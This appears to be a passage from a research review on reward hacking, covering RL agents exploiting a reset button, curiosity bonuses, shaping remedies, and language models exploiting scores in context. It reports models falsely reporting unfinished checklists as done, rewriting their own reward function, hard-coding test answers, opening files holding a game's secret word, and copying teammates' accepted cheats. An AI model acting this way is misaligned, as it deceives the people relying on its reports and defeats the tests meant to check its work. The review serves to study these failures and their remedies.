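### A reward with a ceiling

Metoyer's hunger-like reward differs from a self-grade because an agent can't collect it indefinitely. At each step it pays the fall in total drive, D_t − D_{t+1}. Added up without discounting, every drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only D_0 − D_T remains. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. With a discount factor γ, the return over an episode of T steps is

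$$(D_0-D_1)+\gamma(D_1-D_2)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}(D_{T-1}-D_T)$$

$$=D_0-\Big[(1-\gamma)\big(D_1+\gamma D_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-2}D_{T-1}\big)+\gamma^{T-1}D_T\Big]\le D_0 .$$

The inequality holds because drives are never negative, and the starting drive D_0 is 0.75. No policy can earn more than that from its needs, whether it presses the button, farms the key or does both. An episode that misses the goal has no other reward, so its total is also at most 0.75.

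An agent that presses the button once and then takes a typical 17-step route to the goal does far better. It gets a reward of 0.75 for the press. It gets another 0.97 for reaching the goal at step 18, which discounting at γ = 0.99 reduces to 0.82. If the needs refill by 1/160 per step, their growth subtracts at most 0.03, so the total is at least 1.54. The best policy may therefore use the button, but it also solves the task.

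Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task by finding the shortest solution and replaying it. At every refill rate he combined with the button, every layout had a solution with one or two presses that earned at least 1.46. The shortest route earned 0.75 or less only at the fastest rate (1/20 per step, without a button), on 35 DoorKey layouts. Dropping the key and picking it back up once on the way raised the worst case to 0.97.

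Metoyer made these calculations after the experiments, and they assume an agent that sees the whole grid, while the real agent sees only a patch of it. The limited view can't be what prevented the agents from doing better, because agents without a working button had the same view and all of them solved the task at the slower refill rate. An agent with the button could have ignored it and behaved the same way.

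Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a common policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. In some runs, he also normalized the advantages by rescaling them to a standard average and spread within each batch of experience.

| Runs solved | Without reset | With reset |
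|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, refill 1/160, normalized | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, refill 1/160, not normalized | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, refill 1/40, normalized | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, refill 1/40, not normalized | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, all settings | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor, refill 1/160, normalized | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

When Metoyer replayed the DoorKey agents that had the button, their average total return was about 0.7, less than half of what the best solutions earned. In this case of gaming by learner failure, the agents collected nearly all the reward available from their needs but missed the larger reward beyond it.

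Giving the agent a signal that it could trigger itself was also worse than giving it no signal. With normalization, agents trained on the task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 for agents with the slowly refilling needs and the button. Without normalization, neither group solved it in any run, so the comparison is uninformative.

### Why the learner misses the better policy

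In the four DoorKey settings, the agents pressed the button on 6, 10, 27 and 19 percent of steps, compared with 14 percent for random choices. They didn't press it obsessively, and their overall behaviour stayed close to random. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one episode in six.

Metoyer offers an explanation that he didn't test. A nearly random agent presses often enough to keep its needs low, so it already collects most of the 0.75. It can still learn from the reward, but mainly about when to press. Each press also brings immediate relief, and this happens often, while reaching the goal is rare. The reward for success is then normalized relative to the frequent rewards for relief.

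The loss of guidance must also matter, as it did with the searched reward. With a refill rate of 1/160, the need to grasp is 0.044 seven steps after a press, and picking up the key gives a reward of 0.002, compared with about 0.25 at the start of an episode. The button therefore removes nearly all the reward that would have led the agent to the key and the door. But agents with no such guidance still solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, so the button must also have made learning harder in some other way.

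The training records are consistent with these agents never having learned the task, rather than learning it and then giving it up. Of the 80 agents, 79 reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 of two million steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 showed a clear rise in success followed by a decline, while Metoyer had expected at least 16. He can't tell whether normalization contributed, because without it no run solved the task, even with the task reward alone.

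Farming showed the same kind of failure. In DoorKey without the button, and with normalization on, agents farmed more often when their needs refilled faster: none of 20 at a rate of 1/160, 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. At the fastest rate, 1/20, the farmers kept the need to grasp low, but their other two needs rose almost to the maximum. They received less than −1 per episode from their needs, whereas just solving the task would have given them a positive total.

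Metoyer also tried a fixed bonus for each event, with no limit on repeats. All 20 agents exploited it by repeatedly dropping and grabbing the same key, which was a mistake under the other reward. They picked up the key about 297 times and collected a reward of about 77 per episode. Reaching the goal gives less than 1, so this is gaming by incentive.

Metoyer has no theory that predicts when agents will farm. He wrote down his predictions before each round of experiments, and 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed. A formula for how tempting farming should be did not predict how often it happened. He suspected that agents started farming before they had found the goal, but starting them in the goal's room early in training left 10 of 20 farming, compared with 9 of 20 without that change. He expected bigger bonuses to increase farming when he turned normalization off, but no agent farmed at any bonus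 size. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly for a while (up to 28 times per episode in the typical run at the fastest refill rate), then stopped and solved the task. Metoyer had predicted lasting farming there, and dropped the claim that it generalizes.

### A television with a remote control

Curiosity rewards fall between the two cases. In a common version, the agent learns to predict its next observation, and its intrinsic reward is the prediction error. New places are hard to predict, so the agent gets more reward by going there. Once it can predict a place, the reward fades.

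Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments with curiosity as the only reward, and the agents often did surprisingly well. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, hitting more bricks leaves a more complicated pattern, so an agent looking for surprises also scores points. In a nine-room maze with a reward only in the farthest room, agents that were also rewarded for curiosity usually learned to reach the goal every time, while agents without the curiosity reward never found it.

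The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, but given enough time, the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

A television can trap an agent that is rewarded for prediction error. Suppose it shows picture 0 or picture 1 with equal chance after each press. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every press, however long the agent watches. With γ = 0.99, watching forever gives a discounted return of 0.25/0.01 = 25. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, watching is the better policy unless the designer multiplies the curiosity reward by less than 0.04. Unlike Metoyer's reward, prediction error has no upper limit, so it can give the agent an incentive to neglect the task. Whether it did so in the maze depends on the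 reward for each choice there. An agent that reaches the goal late may have overcome a distraction that offered less reward than the goal.

Designers first tried to make the television uninteresting to the agent. One method has the agent predict only features that help to infer its own actions, which leaves out anything it can't influence. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how this method failed when the agent had a remote control, because it could then change the channel.

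An older idea, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward the agent for the *fall* in its prediction error. In the example above, the error stays at 0.25, so the agent soon earns nothing by watching. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compared several rewards in a 30-by-30 grid where half the cells showed a fresh random pattern of 200 bits on every visit. After 35,000 steps, it measured the error of each agent's model on the other half of the cells, which were learnable. The error was 7.11 for an agent rewarded for prediction error, about what one gets by answering 0.5 for every bit, and 2.94 for an agent rewarded for improvement.

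With random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for failing to predict the output of a fixed random network, the error depended heavily on the network's input. It fell to 2.22 when the input was the agent's state but was 6.84 when the input was the noisy patterns themselves, presumably because the agent had never seen any of the new patterns before.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls robust exploration around distractions such as noisy televisions an open problem and proposes another way to reward progress. According to *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026), that method trains a second model to track changes in prediction error. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct one simple environment in which agents explore badly when they maximize common exploration rewards, including visit counts, prediction error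 and information gain. The agents explore badly by the researchers' criterion because, for each reward, another policy gathers at least as much useful information in every respect and more in some. Even a perfect learner would fall short there, so the fault lies in the rewards.

### Remedies for an incentive and for a failure to learn

Separating grades from reward suits the self-grading model because the model then gains no reward by inflating its grades. Grades on summaries were still inflated by 0.55, which is a calibration problem. Africa and Ting also warn that a model aware of its situation could inflate its grades for other reasons, such as when people use them to decide whether to deploy it. The equivalent in DoorKey would be to stop rewarding satisfied needs. That would make the button useless, but it would also discard a signal that raised solved runs from 11 to 20 when agents couldn't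 tamper with it.

Charging for the reset keeps the signal. Metoyer subtracted a cost for every press, with a refill rate of 1/160 and normalization on.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Median episode length | Steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 635 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 627 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 35 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 22 | 0.0% |

He had calculated that the best policy on a smaller, simplified grid stops pressing the button when the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. He still predicted that PPO would keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1 and solve only 3 of 20 runs. PPO did better than he expected, but agents learned more slowly at that penalty than without a button.

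The refill rate helps explain the jump. If nothing else relieves the needs, a press n steps after the last one gives a reward of 3(n/160)². That exceeds a penalty of 0.01 after 10 steps, but takes 30 steps to exceed a penalty of 0.1. With the smaller penalty, the agent could press every 20 steps and still gain a small net reward each time.

A penalty works in DoorKey because the designer knows which action is the reset. For a self-grading model, the penalty would have to apply to inflated grades, and recognizing those requires an independent measure of quality. A designer who has such a measure could use it as the reward instead.

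Rewarding each event only once is a suitable fix for farming. All 20 agents that Metoyer trained with one-time bonuses solved DoorKey, and none farmed. Needs that never refilled worked about as well as needs that did, so refilling, which made farming possible, brought no measurable gain in speed. However, one-time rewards don't protect against a reset. The searched reward, which gave a bonus for most events only once, was exposed to the same exploit and mostly failed.

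### Corrections that leave the best policy unchanged

Curiosity and other exploration bonuses need a more general fix, because designers rarely know in advance what the agent will find to exploit. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, build on a result that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. It concerns bonuses of the form

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

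where the potential Φ gives each state a number, such as its closeness to the goal. These bonuses telescope too. Over an episode of N steps, they add up to γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0). The agent can't change where it started, and if the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, the other term vanishes. Every policy then collects the same total bonus, so whichever policy was best for the task is still the best. An agent that walks back and forth gains on the way towards the goal and loses it again on the way back.

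Most exploration bonuses don't have this form. Forbes and colleagues convert them by giving the bonus as usual and subtracting it later, with an adjustment for discounting. They tested this in DoorKey with a bonus of 0.025/n for the n-th visit to a square and a discount factor of γ = 0.995. Without the conversion, standing still for a second step adds a bonus of 0.0125, while delaying a goal reward of 1 reduces the return by only about 0.005. Stalling therefore increases the agent's return until about the fifth visit, which is a mild case of gaming by incentive.

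The table gives the average episode length at the end of training, out of a maximum of 640 steps. For the last column, the researchers subtracted the bonus's running average so that the end of an episode wouldn't bring a large penalty.

| When the bonus is taken back | Plain bonus | Bonus minus its average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.0 | not tested |
| At the end of the episode | 634.7 | 51.2 |
| After 10 steps | 37.6 | 38.0 |
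| After 1 step | 35.7 | 37.5 |

Most of the corrected bonuses led to shorter solutions, but with one of them the agent failed almost completely, even though the best policy under that bonus solves the task. Taking back the plain version after one step also failed when the bonus was slightly smaller. The proof covers which policy is best, but not whether a learner will find it. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Minding Motivation* that exploration bonuses can lead agents to neglect the game. According to Metoyer, a correction of this kind reduced some of the reward hacking they measured.

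The limitation matters for the reset button. With Φ = −D, Metoyer's reward is already almost potential-based. The exact version would be D_t − γD_{t+1}, and with the potential set to zero at the end, the agent would earn exactly 0.75 from its needs under every policy. But pressing the button would still give a reward equal to the whole current drive. Solving the task was already the best policy, so the correction has no wrong incentive to fix, and there is little reason to expect it to help the learner.

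*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends the method to potentials that depend on everything the agent has experienced. For an agent facing a television that shows random channels, part of the potential could be the agent's best accuracy so far at predicting a fixed set of events. Watching the channels can't raise that accuracy forever, so the extra reward runs out. Lidayan et al. prove that if the potential never falls and has an upper limit, the best policy under the combined reward eventually comes arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task.

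They also tried several bonuses in Mountain Car, where a car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. A bonus for distance from the valley floor taught the agent to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as the potential removed that exploit but didn't improve learning. Using the greatest distance so far as the potential helped the agent learn faster, and it still reached the goal.

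### With an outer loop added

People, not an outer loop, wrote the learning algorithms for the self-grading models and the agents in DoorKey and the maze. But Africa and Ting's lemma applies to any process that maximizes the reward. If an outer loop scored learners by their total self-grades, the best inner learner would give itself full marks from the first step of every lifetime. If the outer loop scored only work on the task, self-grades would give a learner no advantage, and training should favour learners that ignore them.

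Learner failure is harder to carry over to meta-trained agents, because it depends on the learner. Metoyer used one algorithm with nearly the same settings throughout, and didn't vary the bonus that PPO gives for random behaviour, which may matter for agents that stay so close to random. A meta-trained agent has a different algorithm for learning within its lifetime and might not be trapped by the button. If the button were present in training and the outer loop scored task success, it would favour learners that escape the button. However, the outer loop is often an ordinary policy-gradient method, so the same failure might occur there if its score included a capped reward that almost any inner learner could collect.

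Potential-based corrections are the one remedy here that researchers have tested in meta-RL. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus leaves the best inner learner unchanged for every possible set of tasks if and only if the bonus is the difference of a potential function over the agent's history. In their experiment, an outer loop trained a recurrent network on two-armed bandits with reward probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and ten pulls per lifetime. The outer loop received the bonus, while the network received only the real rewards.

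The bonus was the number of times the agent had pulled the first arm that gave a reward, and it was meant to discourage needless exploration. Agents given this bonus directly stuck with that arm even when it kept losing. That arm can be the worse one, as it is one time in ten when the very first pull wins. Lidayan and colleagues then used the same count as a potential. The outer loop found good agents sooner than it did without any bonus, and the agents still converged to the optimal strategy.

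The stubborn agents had never observed the bonus, so they can't have been pursuing it. Instead, the outer loop had selected a habit that scored well on it. Language models that exploit an external score in context, by contrast, can observe the score and change their behaviour within a single lifetime.

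## Language models that find exploits in context

A language model can observe its score when the score appears in the conversation. A coding assistant might write a program, read that it passed six of eight tests, think about what went wrong and try again. Its weights stay fixed while the record of attempts and results grows. This makes it an in-context learner in the same sense as an RL² agent. The conversation corresponds to the lifetime, each attempt to an episode, and the test result to the observed reward.

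RL² agents and language models acquire the ability to use observed rewards differently. An RL² agent is trained entirely in lifetimes where using those rewards well raises its outer reward. A language model gets much of the ability from predicting text, which also gives it knowledge a bandit agent lacks, such as how test files and graders work. It may therefore come up with an exploit without first finding it by chance. But its training may never have checked whether it learns the right lesson from a failure. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models sometimes leaned towards repeating a tool call after seeing it fail.

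Researchers use the term in-context reward hacking for when a model raises its score from attempt to attempt in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In 2024, Pan and colleagues traced it to feedback loops between a model and its surroundings.

### An honest report that earns a low score

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested four OpenAI models of that time (gpt-4o-mini, gpt-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview) on tasks that Denison and colleagues had designed. There were five, roughly in order of seriousness, and each gave a high reward for bad behaviour:

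1. agreeing with the user about a philosophical question
2. giving the user's bad poems a good rating
3. reporting an unfinished checklist as finished, in a file with a note that the user will double-check
4. doing the same without the note
5. rewriting the program that computes the model's reward

In the checklist tasks, an expensive training run is already under way, and the user wants to know whether everything on the list was done before it began. The model was responsible for some of the items and hasn't done them. Reporting this honestly earns a reward of −1, while claiming the list is complete earns 1. According to the model's instructions, its reward favours honest behaviour, so the −1 contradicts them.

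Without reflection, gpt-4o-mini never made the false claim in 10,240 separate attempts at the fourth task. The researchers then gave it up to ten attempts in one conversation, showing it its score after each failure and prompting it to reflect on how to do better. It made the false claim in 2 percent of 512 such conversations. For the other models, the share rose as high as 97 percent. Some of these cases were less devious than they sound, because the model tried to do the missing work itself, although the user had said it was too late.

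Reflection alone never led to the fifth exploit. Neither gpt-4o nor gpt-4o-mini tampered with its reward function in any conversation.

McKee-Reid and colleagues also used the reflected attempts as training data for gpt-4o-mini. They let the model try a task several times, kept the attempts that scored well, fine-tuned the model on them and moved on to the next task. They never trained the model on the fifth task, and used it to test the model with single attempts and no reflection. In two of three runs, the trained model occasionally rewrote its reward function, once so that it returned 10 regardless of what the model did. This never happened when the training data came from single attempts.

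Here the inner loop found the exploits and the outer loop made them permanent. However, the comparison rests on few runs. Two of the three runs with single attempts stopped early because the model produced too few successes to train on, leaving one complete run to compare with two that used reflection. In the complete single-attempt run, after training on the third task, the model made the false claim in 85 percent of attempts at the fourth. Reflection may matter mainly because it supplies enough examples to keep training going.

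### More attempts or better ones

A sceptic could say that none of this requires learning. If a model exploits a task with probability p on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one exploit in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of finding an exploit, the chance of finding at least one is about 10 percent in ten attempts and 63 percent in a hundred. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about best-of-n selection, where a system draws n answers and returns the one that scores highest. The model learns nothing and could have given any of these answers in a single draw, but a larger n makes it more likely that one of them exploits a rare mistake in the scorer.

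The formula can't account for gpt-4o-mini's results on the checklist. The model made 10,240 attempts without an exploit, which would happen less than one time in twenty if its true rate were 0.03 percent, so the rate was probably lower. Ten independent attempts would then produce an exploit in at most 0.3 percent of conversations, or one or two out of 512, but the researchers saw about ten. The highest single-attempt rate they list for this task is 1.1 percent, for o1-mini. Ten independent attempts at that rate would produce an exploit in 10.5 percent of conversations, far below 97 percent.

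So something in the conversation changed the later attempts. It could have been the scores, the failed attempts themselves, or the prompt asking the model to do better, which amounts to telling it to raise its reward. An experimenter could test whether the scores mattered by keeping the prompt and hiding or scrambling the scores.

Newer work more cleanly separates the effect of feedback from the effect of retrying. *Seq@K* (2026) proposes measuring how often a model succeeds within K attempts when it gets feedback after each failure. The usual measure, Pass@K, ignores feedback, and the two can rank models differently. *Seq@K* is about honest success, but the same comparison works for exploits. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) made it for models whose exploits a reviewer had caught. About 4 percent per round got through when the models could only retry,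 and 8 to 15 percent when they received detailed feedback.

In coding, the effect of feedback has been smaller. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing programming problems so that they contradicted the written task. A program can then pass only by breaking the instructions, for example by recognizing the test's input and returning the answer the test accepts. On real software problems, allowing up to ten submissions with feedback raised the average rate of cheating from 33 to 38 percent. If each submission had an independent 33 percent chance of cheating, ten would almost always include a cheat. Apparently, a model that doesn't cheat on a problem at first usually doesn't cheat on later attempts either. Giving models a way to stop and call for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent, so much of its cheating seems to have come from having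 no other way to stop. The same option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of the earlier games. The models could find and open a file containing the secret word. Three of the five did so, often only after several games, and a model that had done it once almost always did it again.

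The delay is weak evidence of learning, because a model with a constant 20 percent chance of opening the file in each game would also leave it unopened in the first three games about half the time. The repetition is harder to explain by chance, but memory is enough to explain it, because the model has to search for the file the first time and afterwards has its location in context. The rules of the game also didn't forbid reading other files.

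Reviewing past attempts can make agents hack less or more, depending on the task. In *SpecBench*, the gap between the score and real quality widened as agents got more steps. One method of making them review their work lowered the rate of hacking by 19 percentage points on GPU programs but raised it by 21 points on algorithm problems.

### When the feedback is wrong

A model that changes its behaviour after a bad score may be using the score as evidence about the task. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how far models follow such evidence when it is false. They took programming problems and swapped the expected answers of two tests, leaving the rest unchanged. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed. It couldn't edit the tests, and the researchers measured each program's real quality with a separate set of correct, hidden tests.

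Models abandoned correct programs to pass incorrect tests. Over successive turns, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept improving on the original problems but kept getting worse on the altered ones. GPT-5 changed its program to fit an incorrect test, then often changed it back when the next test was correct. For most models, the most common error was to quietly reinterpret the problem. They seemed to conclude that they had misunderstood the task, and solved a different one. Explicitly hard-coding the wrong answers was relatively rare.

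This resembles the bandit agents that Sasnauskas and colleagues gave poisoned rewards. Chen and colleagues count it as reward hacking because the program does better on the visible tests and worse on the task. Trying to deceive someone would be a different problem, and these results contain little evidence that the model was doing so.

Chen and colleagues trained two small open models by RL to repair programs using feedback. The reward came from the correct hidden tests, so it had no flaw to exploit. Even so, training made the models much more likely to follow wrong feedback later.

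| Errors that followed wrong feedback | Before RL | After RL | After RL that included wrong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

Feedback had been reliable in training, and using it raised the outer reward, so the outer loop trained the models to rely on it. This is ordinary meta-RL with a language model as the learner, and it shows that a sound outer reward can produce an inner learner that is easy to mislead. Models trained with some wrong feedback mixed in learned when to keep a correct program. With this extra training, the Qwen model solved 50.5 percent of the altered problems after eight turns, compared with 41.4 percent without it. It did slightly worse on a separate set of problems with correct tests, where relying less on feedback is a disadvantage.

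### Learning from another agent's reward

An agent can also learn from scores that other agents received. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The tasks came from *ImpossibleBench*. In each task, one visible test had a wrong expected value, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

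Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted, labeled by whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then varied what the agents saw. The figures below come from several experiments with the same model.

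| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| No earlier work, but a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |

The recorded method and its label both seem to affect whether agents cheat. The record shows agents a method that passes, which would explain why they copied even rejected cheats. The label shows how the method fared, and changing only the label made a large difference. Information about failure had a smaller effect by itself. When six honest teammates had all failed the faulty test and there was no cheat to copy, 14 percent of agents cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record.

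The deflationary reading, that the agents merely drew again from a fixed set of possible answers, fails for these experiments because a single accepted example changed what they were likely to write. This doesn't show that they wanted acceptance. They may have taken the label as evidence of which rules really applied, and in their written reasoning they often cited the earlier acceptance as a reason for copying. Vaid also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to detect an internal signal of permission to cheat. The signal was somewhat stronger with the labels (0.49) than without them (0.35), but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

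One of Vaid's variations helps to distinguish agents that cheat because they treat the visible test as evidence of correct behavior from agents that cheat only to pass it. In this variation, the record included a note that the test was faulty. The cheat would still pass, so the note should not affect an agent that cheats only to pass. With the note, copying fell from 86 to 44 percent for gpt-4.1 but only from 95 to 81 percent for gpt-5.6-luna. Apparently, many of gpt-4.1's cheats depended on treating the test as correct, while most of gpt-5.6-luna's did not, though an agent can ignore a note for many reasons.

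Skill at learning in context also does not make a model copy exploits. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time, though this may not hold in other settings. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that exploits pass between agents, even from small open models to stronger closed ones. According to Vaid, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 in those tests.

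Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one programming problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12 percent. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

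Outside such experiments, it is hard to tell whether agents learn to cheat from one another or are selected because they were already inclined to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that were supposed to prove mathematical conjectures. One found that it could redefine the symbols in a statement to make the statement trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good technique found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. In another incident, agents passed exploits to one another on a message board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Hu and colleagues add that hacking can become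 more common without imitation when a system that assigns work by score sends more of it to the agents that hack.

### What outlasts the conversation

What a model learns in context is lost when the context ends. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents solved a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 percent cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen nothing. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time. The change in behavior therefore depended mostly on the conversation, and little of it carried over through the notes.

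Other agents keep a memory of past successes and consult it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested such agents and found that they picked up shortcuts that had accompanied success but didn't serve the user. In its example, a customer service agent offers refunds that nobody asked for. Wahi reports a case from a working product, where an automatic search revised the prompt of a system that looks for defects. The new prompt used vocabulary favoured by the judge that graded the system's explanations. The pass rate for those explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

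A bad line in a shared prompt can do more damage than a bad answer in one conversation because it affects every later conversation. The line is also easier to find and delete than a behavior trained into the weights. Vaid proposes that systems label work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. Other agents could still copy rejected cheats from the record, and Vaid leaves open whether removing them would stop the cheating from spreading.

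### Adapting under a cost limit

A different remedy builds a limit into the learner. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train agents that observe a cost as well as a reward after each action, and that receive a budget δ for the cost of an episode. Their agents are meta-trained for simulated navigation and movement, and are not language models. With G for the return of an episode and C for its total cost, the outer loop solves

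$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N}G(\tau_k)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(\tau_k)]\le\delta\;\text{ for every episode }k .$$

The limit applies to every episode because the agent is still exploring in the early ones, when accidents are likely. Training subtracts a penalty of λ times the total excess over the limit, and raises λ as long as any episode exceeds it. Suppose the limit is 5 and three episodes average 8, 5 and 2. The average across episodes is 5, but the penalty is still 3λ because being under the limit in the third episode doesn't offset the excess in the first. Moeini and colleagues prove that the solutions of this procedure are the best policies within the limit, provided that such a policy exists and a standard technical condition holds. The weights stay fixed after training, but the agent still adapts to goals and obstacles in new positions, and a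 user can raise the limit to make it bolder or lower it to make it more careful.

The trained network receives the budget only as an input, so it can still choose an action that will overspend. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before each action. Several learned models predict the cost still to come, and the check uses the highest prediction. If an action's predicted cost is 5 and only 2 remains in the budget, the check multiplies the action's weight by e⁻³, or about 0.05. On five benchmarks, this kept the average cost the same or lower, and it raised the return on four of them. The method's guarantee depends on how accurate the learned predictions are. The limit applies to the average cost over all episodes, so three episodes costing 8, 5 and 2 would satisfy a limit of 5.

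Both methods assume that someone has defined a cost and that the agent observes it accurately. In DoorKey, the designer could assign a cost to each press of the reset button, and Metoyer showed that a high enough cost works. An exploit that the designer hasn't thought of has no assigned cost, so the agent can use it freely without exceeding its budget. The agent might also learn to tamper with the cost signal.

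Penalizing a coding model for cheating would require a way to detect cheats. Vaid's first automatic detector was correct for 78 percent of the programs it flagged. A revised version was correct more than 99 percent of the time for one family of exploits, on problems where Vaid knew which test was wrong.

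## Whether trained language models pursue the reward itself

A cheat that one agent copies from another is usually lost when the conversation ends. Reinforcement learning can turn such a cheat into a lasting tendency because it changes the model's weights. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that we shouldn't expect this training to produce models that want high scores just because it follows a grader's scores. His argument, known by the slogan "reward is not the optimization target", is still the strongest case against reading reward hacking as a desire for reward.

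### What a reward does to a network

Turner starts from the fact that methods such as REINFORCE and PPO use a reward to strengthen the computations that came before it. Those computations need not involve the idea of reward at all. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press triggers an update. The network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the update strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish in front of you, grab it". The argument then has four steps:

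1. An update mainly strengthens computations that the network has just run.
2. Early in training, those computations concern the task, because the network knows nothing about rewards.
3. The network therefore comes to value things in the world, such as tidy floors, before it understands its own training.
4. Once it does understand, it has a reason to leave the button alone. Pressing the button would reinforce button pressing, and a robot that spends its time pressing buttons leaves the floor dirty.

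Training that selects for high reward needn't produce agents that want reward, because it also selects for whatever goes along with reward. That is why training couldn't separate a model that pursues light from one that pursues button presses. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction, but people don't organize their lives around having as many descendants as possible. Theorems that RL converges on the policy with the most reward don't prove otherwise, because they assume that the agent keeps trying every action. A real agent can avoid an action whose effects it foresees, as a person can avoid addiction by never trying the drug.

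The second step is weak for language models. A model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and unit tests before it receives its first reward. A thought such as "the tests check only two inputs" can therefore occur early and be followed by a high reward. Turner has since accepted this point and now thinks models that pursue reward are more likely than they seemed in 2022. But Turner distinguishes finding an unintended way to pass a test from trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake. Turner still predicts that ordinary RL won't by itself produce a model that reliably pursues the reward signal for its own sake at the expense of its task.

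### Why many graded tasks might matter

Højmark and colleagues expect more RL to favour working out what the grader checks, because this can help almost anywhere, whereas a habit of skipping difficult tests helps only where there are tests.

A small calculation shows how variety could matter. Suppose a model thinks about the grader with probability p and then earns g on average, and otherwise earns q. Its expected reward is J = pg + (1 − p)q. If a single weight a sets p through the usual S-shaped logistic curve, the gradient is

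$$\frac{dJ}{da}=p(1-p)(g-q).$$

When p is small, training increases it slowly. Suppose p starts at 0.01, with g = 0.9 and q = 0.5, and the model's ordinary skill q improves by the same kind of update. With steps of size 1 on a single task, q reaches 0.9 after about 13 steps. By then, thinking about the grader no longer has an advantage, and p has risen only from 1 percent to about 1.02 percent.

Suppose there are many tasks, each with its own ordinary skill, and the tendency to think about the grader is common to all of them. Training on each task raises p a little before that task's own skill catches up. About 60 tasks bring p to one half, or nearly 600 if p starts at 0.001.

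The result depends on the assumption that ordinary skills don't carry over from one task to another. Many do, including arithmetic and debugging. Graders also differ, so what a model learns about one may not help with the next. Varied training could favour attention to the grader, but finding out whether it does requires experiments.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

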